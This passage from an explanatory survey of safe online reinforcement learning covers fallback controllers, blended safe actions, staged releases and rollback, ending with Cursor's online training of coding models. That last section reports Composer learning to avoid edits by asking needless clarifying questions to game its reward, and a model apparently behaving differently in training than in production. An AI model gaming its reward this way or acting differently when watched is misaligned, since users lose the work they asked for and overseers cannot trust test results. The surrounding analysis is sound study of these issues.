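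This result requires a perfect filter and an environment that doesn't change. The operator of a load balancer doesn't know exactly which queue lengths still allow recovery, and those lengths change with the traffic. Like the earlier theorem, the result concerns final performance and doesn't establish how long learning takes.

### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Hamadanian and colleagues found that a safeguard helped learning. In their simulated service, each request went to the shortest of ten queues. Every half second, the learner chose either to wait between 3 and 300 milliseconds before sending duplicates or to send none. If any queue exceeded 50 jobs, the safeguard turned off duplicates until every queue had fewer than three.

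The system was trained on traffic from a production cluster, with three random seeds. Without the safeguard, the worst waits could be ten times as long, and in some runs the system never learned and queues grew beyond tens of thousands of jobs.

In *Loss-tolerant neural video codec aware congestion control for real time video communication*, Xia, Li and Jiang (2024) found that a safeguard hindered learning. They trained OnRL, a system that learns how fast to send data during a video call, on simulated networks. Its fallback is GCC, a hand-written rule widely used for video calls in web browsers, which takes over when the delay between packets becomes too irregular. OnRL spent over 70% of its time trying increases in the sending rate when it had the fallback, but tried increases and decreases about equally without it. During the first 30 seconds of training on one network, the fallback took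 control 160 times, for a total of eight seconds.

Xia and colleagues then varied how easily the fallback took over. A more sensitive trigger gave better service during training but made learning slower. This is direct evidence of a trade-off, although it comes from a single simulated network.

Their main result is weaker evidence against safeguards. They built a learner with no fallback, relying instead on video compression that tolerates lost packets, and it finished training in 78 minutes, about 41% faster than OnRL. But they had also changed the reward and the learner's set of actions. The new learner was also about 41% faster than Aurora, which was designed for offline training, so removing the fallback may explain only part of the gain.

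### Why a safeguard can help or hinder

The most important difference is probably what happens after a mistake if nobody intervenes. In Hamadanian and colleagues' service, once the queues are long enough, every job takes more than 300 milliseconds. Every setting except "no duplicates" then duplicates every job, which makes the queues longer. The queues keep reaching lengths the learner has never seen, so it can't practise in any one situation long enough to learn a remedy.

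Neural networks often choose badly in unfamiliar states, and in a queueing system those choices lead to even less familiar states. Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano (2024) call this an *extrapolation loop* in *Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization*. They break the loop by handing control to a policy known to be stable, and they prove that the long-run average queue stays finite. But a finite average queue could still be far too long to meet a service threshold.

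A video call recovers more easily. Xia and colleagues' example network could hold only 30 kilobytes of waiting data and dropped any further packets. Even at 0.6 megabits per second, the slowest link in their training range, a full queue drains in 0.4 seconds once sending stops. An unprotected learner can therefore ruin a call repeatedly and still get useful experience, so the safeguard is there to protect users and isn't needed for learning to continue.

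Fallback controllers also slow the collection of usable training data. Many learning algorithms, including those used for OnRL and the load balancer, can train only on actions chosen by the learner's own policy, so they must discard data collected under the fallback. For OnRL, this was eight seconds out of 30, so collecting the same amount of usable data would take about 36% longer at that rate. Wigmore and colleagues instead adapted the learning method to account for interventions, and their algorithms outperformed both classical rules and earlier online learners.

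Trigger settings also differ. The two queueing systems returned control only when the queues were empty or nearly empty, so the learner restarted without a backlog. OnRL's takeovers lasted a twentieth of a second on average, so they repeatedly interrupted the learner's attempts. But a long takeover prevents the learner from practising how to recover from a backlog.

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show that a fallback trigger can reduce the performance of even a fully trained policy. They gave Pensieve, a video-streaming policy, a simpler rule to fall back on when its situation seemed unfamiliar or its estimates became unreliable. One trigger required three unfamiliar readings in a row, to avoid reacting to noise. On networks like those used in training, the protected versions did better than the simple rule but worse than unprotected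 Pensieve. Across 30 combinations in which the training and test networks differed, protection improved the mean, median and worst results. Such a trigger would be harder to set during training, because exploration deliberately leads to unfamiliar situations.

### Letting the learner see the consequences

A safeguard can also prevent the learner from finding out why an action is bad. OnRL's fallback cut the sending rate whenever delays rose, so the learner had little chance to practise cutting it. It could also leave OnRL unprepared for networks with short queues, which lose packets before delays rise enough to trigger the fallback.

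Hamadanian and colleagues worked around this problem in video streaming. A player keeps a few seconds of downloaded video in reserve and stalls if the reserve runs out. At first, the learner chose picture quality only when the reserve was large, and a simple rule chose it otherwise. This protected viewers, but the learner learned nothing about choosing quality when the reserve was small.

The solution was to give the learner a false, lower figure for the reserve. Suppose the real reserve is 18 seconds and the learner receives a figure of 5. It chooses a four-second piece of video that takes 8 seconds to download. The real reserve falls to 14 seconds, so the viewer sees no stall, but in the learner's version the reserve runs out and the video stalls for three seconds. In one test on a difficult set of networks, this method avoided the severe stalling of unprotected training without harming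 final performance. The method is possible because simple arithmetic predicts the reserve, whereas it is much harder to predict what would have happened in ten interacting queues.

Another approach is to blend the learner's action with the safe one instead of switching between them. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, argue that switching deprives the learner of information. When the fallback takes over, many different proposed actions lead to the same result, so the learner can't tell which proposals were better. Their method, AutoSafe, uses

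action = (1 − λ) × learner's action + λ × safe action.

The weight λ is 0 well inside the safe region and rises to 1 at its boundary. If m is the remaining safety margin, from 1 down to 0, then

λ = (e^(p(1−m)) − 1) ÷ (e^p − 1).

The system learns p, which controls how late the safe action takes effect. With half the margin left, the safe action has a weight of 38% if p is 1 and less than 1% if p is 10. Blending also reduces the random variation in the learner's actions, so the system explores less as the margin shrinks.

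Cao and colleagues compared blending with switching on four simulated tasks, using the same safe controller and five random seeds. Blending had no violations in the main results. Its biggest advantage was on a flying task, where its average return was 741. Switching averaged 17.5 on that task and had 50 violations. On a blood-sugar control task, neither method had violations and switching had a slightly higher return.

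The trigger setting also affects this comparison. The table shows results for a four-legged robot crossing uneven ground. The safe controller acts earlier when the takeover margin is higher, and at a margin of 1 it is always in control.

| Takeover margin | Return, blending | Violations, blending | Return, switching | Violations, switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,485 | 1.0 | 1,559 | 1.4 |
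| 0.25 | 2,550 | 0.6 | 2,073 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2,015 | 0 | 1,881 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 1,479 | 0 | 1,970 | 0 |
| 1 | 1,417 | 0 | 1,417 | 0 |

At the lowest margin, blending had a much higher return than switching but averaged one violation per run. At a margin of 0.75, neither method had violations, and switching had the higher return. Returns varied widely between seeds, so the smaller differences mean little.

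Cao and colleagues also trained a physical cart to balance a pole in three runs, and the system relied less on the safe controller as it improved. The method needs a model good enough to design that controller, and it suits actions that are numbers, such as a motor's force. A load balancer could blend two time limits, but it couldn't blend two choices of which machine gets a request.

### Time under fallback

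Users may get good service while the learner learns almost nothing, and the time below threshold does not show this. An operator should therefore also record the *time under fallback*, the total time the fallback is in control. In OnRL's first 30 seconds, the fallback was in control for eight seconds, or 27% of the time.

Suppose an operator repeats run A with a fallback that answers 91% of requests on time, and limits the learner's time in control so that average performance stays at 90%. Assume the learner improves only from its own time in control and leaves no backlog for the fallback.

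In run A's first hour, the learner answered 70% of requests on time. It can now be in control for only one minute in every 21, because each minute at 70% needs 20 minutes of the fallback controller at 91% to bring the average up to 90%. The learner therefore takes 21 hours to get the practice it got in that first hour. It takes 13 hours to get the second hour's practice and six to get the third's.

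| | Run A | With a 91% fallback | With a 95% fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time below threshold | 3 hours | 0 | 0 |
| Shortfall area | 37 point-hours | 0 | 0 |
| Time under fallback | 0 | 37 hours | 7.4 hours |
| Time for the learner to reach 95% | 5 hours | 42 hours | 12.4 hours |

Both fallbacks remove the shortfall, but with the weaker one, learning takes more than eight times as long as in run A. The time under fallback equals run A's shortfall area divided by the fallback's margin above the threshold. A better fallback therefore allows much faster learning, but there is less to gain from replacing it.

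Time under fallback should decline as the learner improves, but Cao and colleagues found that this decline can stall when the learner and the safe controller have different goals. In their experiment, the safe controller steered the cart towards the centre of its track, while the learner had to balance the pole 10 or 20 centimetres away. With switching, the rate of takeovers stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, and errors in the learner's value estimates rose sharply. With blending, reliance on the safe controller kept falling. A load balancer could have a similar conflict if its best policy sends duplicates and its fallback never does.

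Little time under fallback isn't necessarily good, because the trigger may react too late. The operator should compare this time with the time below threshold and record when the two overlap. An overlap may mean that the fallback is still clearing a backlog or that it can't restore performance. The shortest-queue rule, for example, can't drain the queues if requests arrive faster than all the machines together can process them. In one experiment with video calls, performance degraded despite a fallback.

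### Counting harm after each change

When conditions keep changing, a learner may disrupt service many times as it adapts. If every shift in traffic caused a three-hour disruption like run A's, an error budget of 7.2 hours a month would cover only two shifts. An operator should therefore measure the time below threshold and the shortfall area after each change, as well as over the whole run.

Hamadanian and colleagues reduced this repeated exploration by exploring once for each new kind of traffic. Their system kept a separate policy for each kind and chose between them based on arrival rates and job sizes. If traffic switched 30 times among three patterns, the system would need three periods of exploration instead of as many as 30. A single policy tended to get worse at handling old patterns as it learned new ones. Separate policies still worked well when the system misidentified the traffic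 10% of the time.

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026) tests a way of intervening before the learner falls behind changing conditions. The system predicts how much conditions are about to change and divides this by the largest change from which the learner has reliably recovered. If the ratio exceeds 1, the system lowers its risk limit. It then replaces any action above that limit with the least risky permitted action, or with a cautious fallback if none is permitted. Another version penalises risky actions in the learner's reward, and a third does both.

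The paper tested these versions on a simulated car joining a motorway, with 20,000 training steps and ten random seeds. A violation was a collision or a dangerously small gap. The table gives the share of steps with a violation.

| Version | First 1,000 steps after a change | Worst 1,000 steps | 3,000–5,000 steps after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6.9% | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Penalty only | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.0% |
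| Replacement only | 5.1% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Both | 4.4% | 5.4% | 4.0% |

Combining the penalty with replacement gave the lowest rate just after a change, while replacement alone did best on the other two measures. However, in the rows for the penalty and for replacement, the average over 1,000-step periods exceeds the worst such period. This is impossible if all the columns describe the same records with the stated window lengths.

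The figures also don't isolate the harm from each change. Traffic conditions had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so the first 1,000 steps after one change contained about 500 others. The paper acknowledges that the windows overlap, and the unprotected learner's early and late rates are almost identical. An operator can measure recovery from a single change only if the learner has time to recover before the next one. Otherwise, the operator can measure only the overall rate of harm.

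The paper also lacks a full analysis of task performance. A car can avoid some dangerous gaps by waiting longer to join the motorway, so the lower violation rates don't show whether the protected learner also drove well.

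## Better starting policies, smaller updates and limited exposure

A fallback controller responds when the learner's performance falls below the service threshold or comes close to it. An operator can also make these failures rarer by starting from a better policy and updating it in smaller steps. Giving the learner only part of the traffic limits how many users the remaining failures affect.

### Learning from the incumbent's records

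Agarwal and colleagues measured how live training affects video calls by training a learner on emulated calls. Every round, 30 machines each ran a one-minute call over a recorded network trace, and the learner then updated its policy. If the learner badly overloaded the network, the existing hand-written algorithm, GCC, temporarily took over.

Compared with GCC, 62% of calls had a lower average bitrate (the amount of video received per second) and 43% froze more. The largest drop in bitrate was 1.9 megabits per second, while an average call received about 1.03. The freeze rate (the share of a call spent frozen) rose by as much as 79%. The fallback prevented little of this because it took over only after severe problems appeared, and a policy that sends far too little video gives users a poor picture without overloading anything.

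The 62% figure looks worse than it is, because if GCC had run twice over the same traces, close to half the calls would probably have had a lower bitrate the second time by chance. The size of the worst drops is better evidence of harm.

Agarwal and colleagues' alternative, Mowgli, learns from GCC's logs. GCC usually reacts to network changes correctly but late, so its logs contain good actions at the wrong times. In one example, it took 3 seconds to cut its sending rate after bandwidth fell, and in another it took 40 seconds to raise the rate after bandwidth rose. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a controller with advance knowledge of the network, using only the actions in each GCC log, could raise bitrate by 19% and cut freezes by 80%, so a learner could improve a lot without trying new actions.

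Mowgli's bitrate was 14.5% to 39.2% higher than GCC's, depending on the percentile of calls, and within 0.5% to 13.1% of the bitrate from online training. The table shows freeze rates in emulated calls.

| Percentile of calls | GCC | Mowgli | Online training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75th | 2.09% | 0.77% | 0.66% |
| 90th | 7.09% | 2.87% | 2.41% |

The online figures come from whichever version did best on the test calls, which makes online training look better than it is. They also exclude the harm done during training. Mowgli's real disadvantage may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

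On mobile networks in four US cities, Mowgli again had a higher bitrate than GCC, but their freeze rates were statistically indistinguishable. Freezes are rare, and each policy had only 120 runs in each of two settings, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

Logs are useful only for the conditions they cover. A version of Mowgli trained on 4G and 5G logs did badly on wired and 3G networks. Its median bitrate was 45.8% lower than that of a version trained on wired and 3G logs, and its 75th-percentile freeze rate was 40 times as high. Training on both sets of logs removed most of the problem.

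The penalty on unfamiliar actions also trades bitrate for fewer freezes. Without it, the 90th-percentile freeze rate was 11 times as high. Two stronger penalties cut freezes by about 57% but lowered bitrate by 35% and 72%.

### Transferred policies in mobile networks

A learner can also use a policy trained on a similar task. *Safe and Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning-based O-RAN Slicing* (Nagib, Abou-zeid and Hassanein, 2023) describes a simulated learner that divides a base station's capacity among voice calls, video and virtual-reality games. For the first 3,000 of its 10,000 steps, the learner could draw on an "expert" policy trained earlier on other traffic.

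They compared three ways of using the expert. *Policy reuse* takes the expert's action. *Policy distillation*, as they implement it, takes the available action closest to the midpoint between the expert's choice and the learner's. If the expert would give games 60% of the capacity and the learner 20%, games get about 40%. A hybrid switches randomly between reuse and distillation. Under all three, the learner sometimes acts alone.

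Policy reuse started well when the expert had trained on similar traffic, but had almost the worst start when the traffic was different. The hybrid's average initial reward, a measure of jumpstart, was at least 7.7% higher than that of policy reuse. Its reward varied at least 64.6% less within a run, and the share of runs that converged was at least 20.7% higher. Policy reuse took the fewest steps on average to converge, but that average covers only the runs that converged, which were at most 82.8% of the total.

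These results provide little evidence about bad runs, because Nagib and colleagues reported only the best 64 runs of each method. The hybrid also had an extra setting with five possible values, so its best 64 may have come from a larger pool. None of the measures counts breaches of a service agreement, and a reward that varies little could still be consistently low.

Nagib and colleagues measured breaches in their later system, SafeSlice. They ran each trained policy for 10,000 steps in tests where the traffic could change and the delay limit for games could tighten from 10 to 5 milliseconds. A competing Lagrangian method kept breaches low only when conditions matched its training. SafeSlice kept them low in all the tests, but did worse under the tighter limit. Its delay predictor was typically off by about 4.4 milliseconds, nearly as much as the 5-millisecond limit. Keeping breaches low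 also took more network capacity than an unconstrained learner used.

### Training on physical robots

In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a robot arm to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching nearby parts. Before each action, a model estimates the risk of a future safety violation and how well its data support that estimate. If the risk is too high or the support is too weak, a recovery policy takes over and steers the arm somewhere safer.

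The comparison method used the same recovery policy but triggered it based only on predicted risk, using the kind of failure predictor that Srinivasan and colleagues introduced in 2020. The success rates are for the final policies, and the counts of unsafe events are averages per training run.

| Task | Success, risk only | Success, SEVI | Unsafe events, risk only | Unsafe events, SEVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
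| Removing a block from a stack (simulated) | 75% | 81% | 220 | 154 |
| Fitting a nut onto a peg (simulated) | 61% | 67% | 358 | 310 |
| Plugging in a USB connector (physical) | 68% | 83% | 35 | 15 |

A standard learner with no recovery policy had 56 unsafe events on the physical task and a success rate of 71%. SEVI had 32 unsafe events and a success rate of 66% when it did not account for the uncertainty of its risk estimates, so nearly all of its advantage on this task came from detecting when those estimates were unreliable.

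Each method had only three training sessions of three hours each on the physical robot. SEVI still had 15 events per session, or one every 12 minutes, and Shithil and Liu offer no guarantee that violations will stop.

Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, combined a recovery policy with small updates. They trained a control policy for a four-legged robot in simulation, froze it, and then fine-tuned the robot's behaviour by adding a *low-rank* correction. A layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by a table of numbers called weights. If the table has 256 rows and 256 columns, ordinary fine-tuning can change all 65,536 weights independently. A rank-1 correction instead assigns one number to each row and one to each column, 512 in total, and training adjusts only these. Each weight changes by the product of its row's number and its column's number. The correction starts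 at zero, so the robot begins with exactly the behaviour it learned in simulation.

The table gives the average number of falls, collisions and similar failures during fine-tuning, over four random seeds.

| Method | Trotting | Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| Full updates, no recovery policy | 14.25 | 69 |
| Full updates with recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| SLowRL | 0 | 2 |

The paper's text and table give different failure figures. The text reports no failures for SLowRL, and 27 rather than the table's 17.5 for jumping with full updates and a recovery policy. The abstract's "near-zero safety violations" fits the table better. SLowRL had the fewest failures in both the text and the table, but the claim of a zero failure rate is unreliable.

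SLowRL regained the robot's original simulated performance 38% sooner than full updates for trotting and 55% sooner for jumping. On the physical robot, an hour of fine-tuning with SLowRL raised the average jumping reward from −19 to −7, while full updates with the recovery policy levelled off near −15. Daneshmand and colleagues didn't test small updates without the recovery policy, so their results don't show how safe small updates are on their own.

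Restricting the updates didn't limit final performance here. Corrections of rank 2, 4 and 8 didn't overtake rank 1 even after 230 minutes. However, the robot was on flat ground, and Daneshmand and colleagues acknowledge that stairs or debris may require larger changes.

Small updates work only if the starting policy is nearly right. Agarwal and colleagues expect a video-call policy trained in simulation to need major revisions in live use. Small updates may still be enough for robots if simulators reproduce a robot's body more accurately than they reproduce the internet. An operator should therefore measure how badly the starting policy performs on the real system before restricting how much it can change.

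### Who bears the cost of a head start?

Some of these gains are real improvements in the trade-off between speed and safety, because the better method learned more and failed less than a method with the same main components. SEVI and its comparison method used the same recovery policy. SLowRL and full updates used the same starting policy and, in one comparison, the same recovery policy.

Compared with learning from scratch, though, some of the effort and failures come before the count of unsafe events begins. For the USB task, Shithil and Liu used 50 successful demonstrations and 200 recordings of a person steering the arm away from near-failures. They also set the triggers using 50 successful and 50 failed attempts. Those 50 failures outnumber the 45 unsafe events across SEVI's three training sessions, although staged failures under supervision may do less damage.

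SafeSlice's predictor needs records of what happens under many divisions of capacity, including poor ones. Nagib and colleagues generated these records in simulation. An operator who collected them on a live network would have to try poor divisions on real users, which is a form of exploration. Mowgli avoids this by learning from logs that GCC produces while serving users as usual. However, its best achievable performance is somewhat lower than with online training, and it performs poorly where the logs have gaps.

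Preparation that harms users can still be worthwhile if it helps with several training runs. Suppose preparing a head start for the load balancer adds 50 point-hours of shortfall but reduces the shortfall in each later run from 37 point-hours, as in run A, to 6, as in run B. The total shortfall, including preparation, is 19 point-hours higher than without the head start after one run, but 12 lower after two.

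### Releasing a policy to part of the traffic

In a *staged release*, a new policy starts with a small share of the traffic, and the operator increases the share as long as performance remains acceptable. This limits the damage from a bad policy mainly by giving the operator time to react.

Suppose the current policy answers 95% of requests on time and a new policy answers only 90%. Telling these rates apart takes about 290 independent requests to the new policy, if the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the drop. At a thousand requests an hour, collecting them takes 17 minutes if the new policy handles all the traffic and about three hours if it handles a tenth. Either way, the new policy causes about 15 extra late answers in that time. If an engineer then takes an hour to act, the full release causes another 50 and the smaller one only 5.

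The benefit is less clear when the policy is still learning. If run A's progress depended only on how many requests it had handled, giving it a tenth of the traffic would stretch its three bad hours to thirty, with the same 370 excess late answers. With the other nine-tenths going to an incumbent at 95%, the combined service would never fall below 92.5%, so it would spend no time below the threshold. The operator therefore has to measure the learner's share separately to detect the harm during a staged release.

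The operator also has to decide whether the same users always get the learner. Rotating users spreads the risk that poor service drives someone away permanently, as can happen in the health apps that Gazi and colleagues study. But it makes delayed effects harder to trace to one policy, because each person has experienced both.

Splitting traffic between two policies works badly when they share drivers or machines. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes how the ride-hailing company Lyft dealt with this in 2021 when testing a learner that matches drivers to riders. Before releasing the learner worldwide, Lyft ran *switchback* tests, which alternate between policies over time. The learner eventually brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue. Each period in a switchback test must be long enough for the effects of the previous policy to fade. In a load balancer, for example,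 a backlog left by the learner would otherwise lower the incumbent's measured performance.

Behdin and colleagues argue that keeping a policy fixed is no safer, because its performance declines as conditions change until somebody retrains it. The strength of this argument depends on how fast conditions change. In Yan and colleagues' video-streaming trial, daily retraining made no detectable difference. Behdin and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback policy ready and continuing to monitor after release, since a policy that passes a test may later change.

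### Tests before each update, and rollback

An operator who frequently updates a policy needs tests that limit the combined risk of many updates. Releasing an update every five hours means 144 releases in a 30-day month. If each independently has a 1% chance of being harmful and still passing its tests, the chance of at least one harmful release that month is 76%.

Small losses can also accumulate. If the operator compares each version only with the one before, a drop of 0.05 percentage points will almost certainly go unnoticed, but 144 such drops add up to 7.2 points. Comparing every version with a fixed reference, such as the original incumbent, would reveal the decline.

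When a harmful version does reach the live service, the operator can *roll back*, or return to an earlier version. This restores the earlier policy but doesn't clear any backlog the harmful version left. If a faulty reward caused the problem, the operator also has to correct the reward before training resumes, or the learner may acquire the same behaviour again.

### Language models trained on users' responses

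Cursor describes this kind of frequent release for its two coding models. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) covers Tab, which suggests code. A 2026 account by Jackson and colleagues covers Composer, which edits code on request.

| | Tab, September 2025 | Composer, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per update | 1.5 to 2 hours | about 5 hours |
| Checks before release | none described | test suites |
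| Reported effects | 21% fewer suggestions, 28% higher acceptance rate | 2.28% more edits kept, 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, 10.3% less delay |

Both models learn from data that the current version has generated, so Cursor has to release each version to obtain the data for the next update. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate Tab's reward with a simplified version, which gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

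0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. This reward sets a threshold for each suggestion but doesn't set a minimum level of service during training.

Tab's users reportedly saw fewer unwanted suggestions. Tab made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and nearly all of the reduction was in rejected ones. Acceptance doesn't show whether the code was correct. For Composer, Cursor also measures whether edits stay in the user's code, which is a better indication of correctness.

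Composer's pre-release tests didn't prevent every problem. The model issued broken commands, and it also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the edit rate was falling and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch, because real users complain when a model doesn't do its job. That is plausible, but it relies on some users encountering the bad behaviour first.

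Tests before release can also mislead if the model behaves differently once deployed. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and that it behaves differently in training than in production.

Live comparisons avoid that problem, but they need a measure that differs from the reward. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to training a coding assistant online, recommends comparing the new model's acceptance rate with the original's as a final step. Since the model is also trained on acceptances, a version that had learned to write poor code that users accept could pass. The comparison also comes after online training, so it doesn't protect the users whose responses supplied the training data.

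Cursor's two accounts give average improvements but omit how many versions failed their tests, how many Cursor withdrew after release, and how bad the worst one was. They also omit how many users received Composer's broken commands or needless questions, and for how long. Without a stated service threshold and a performance record for each version, outsiders can't calculate time below threshold or shortfall area. The amounts could be large even if every lapse was brief, because Tab handles 400 million requests a day. A faulty version that served all users for two hours would handle about 33 million of them.
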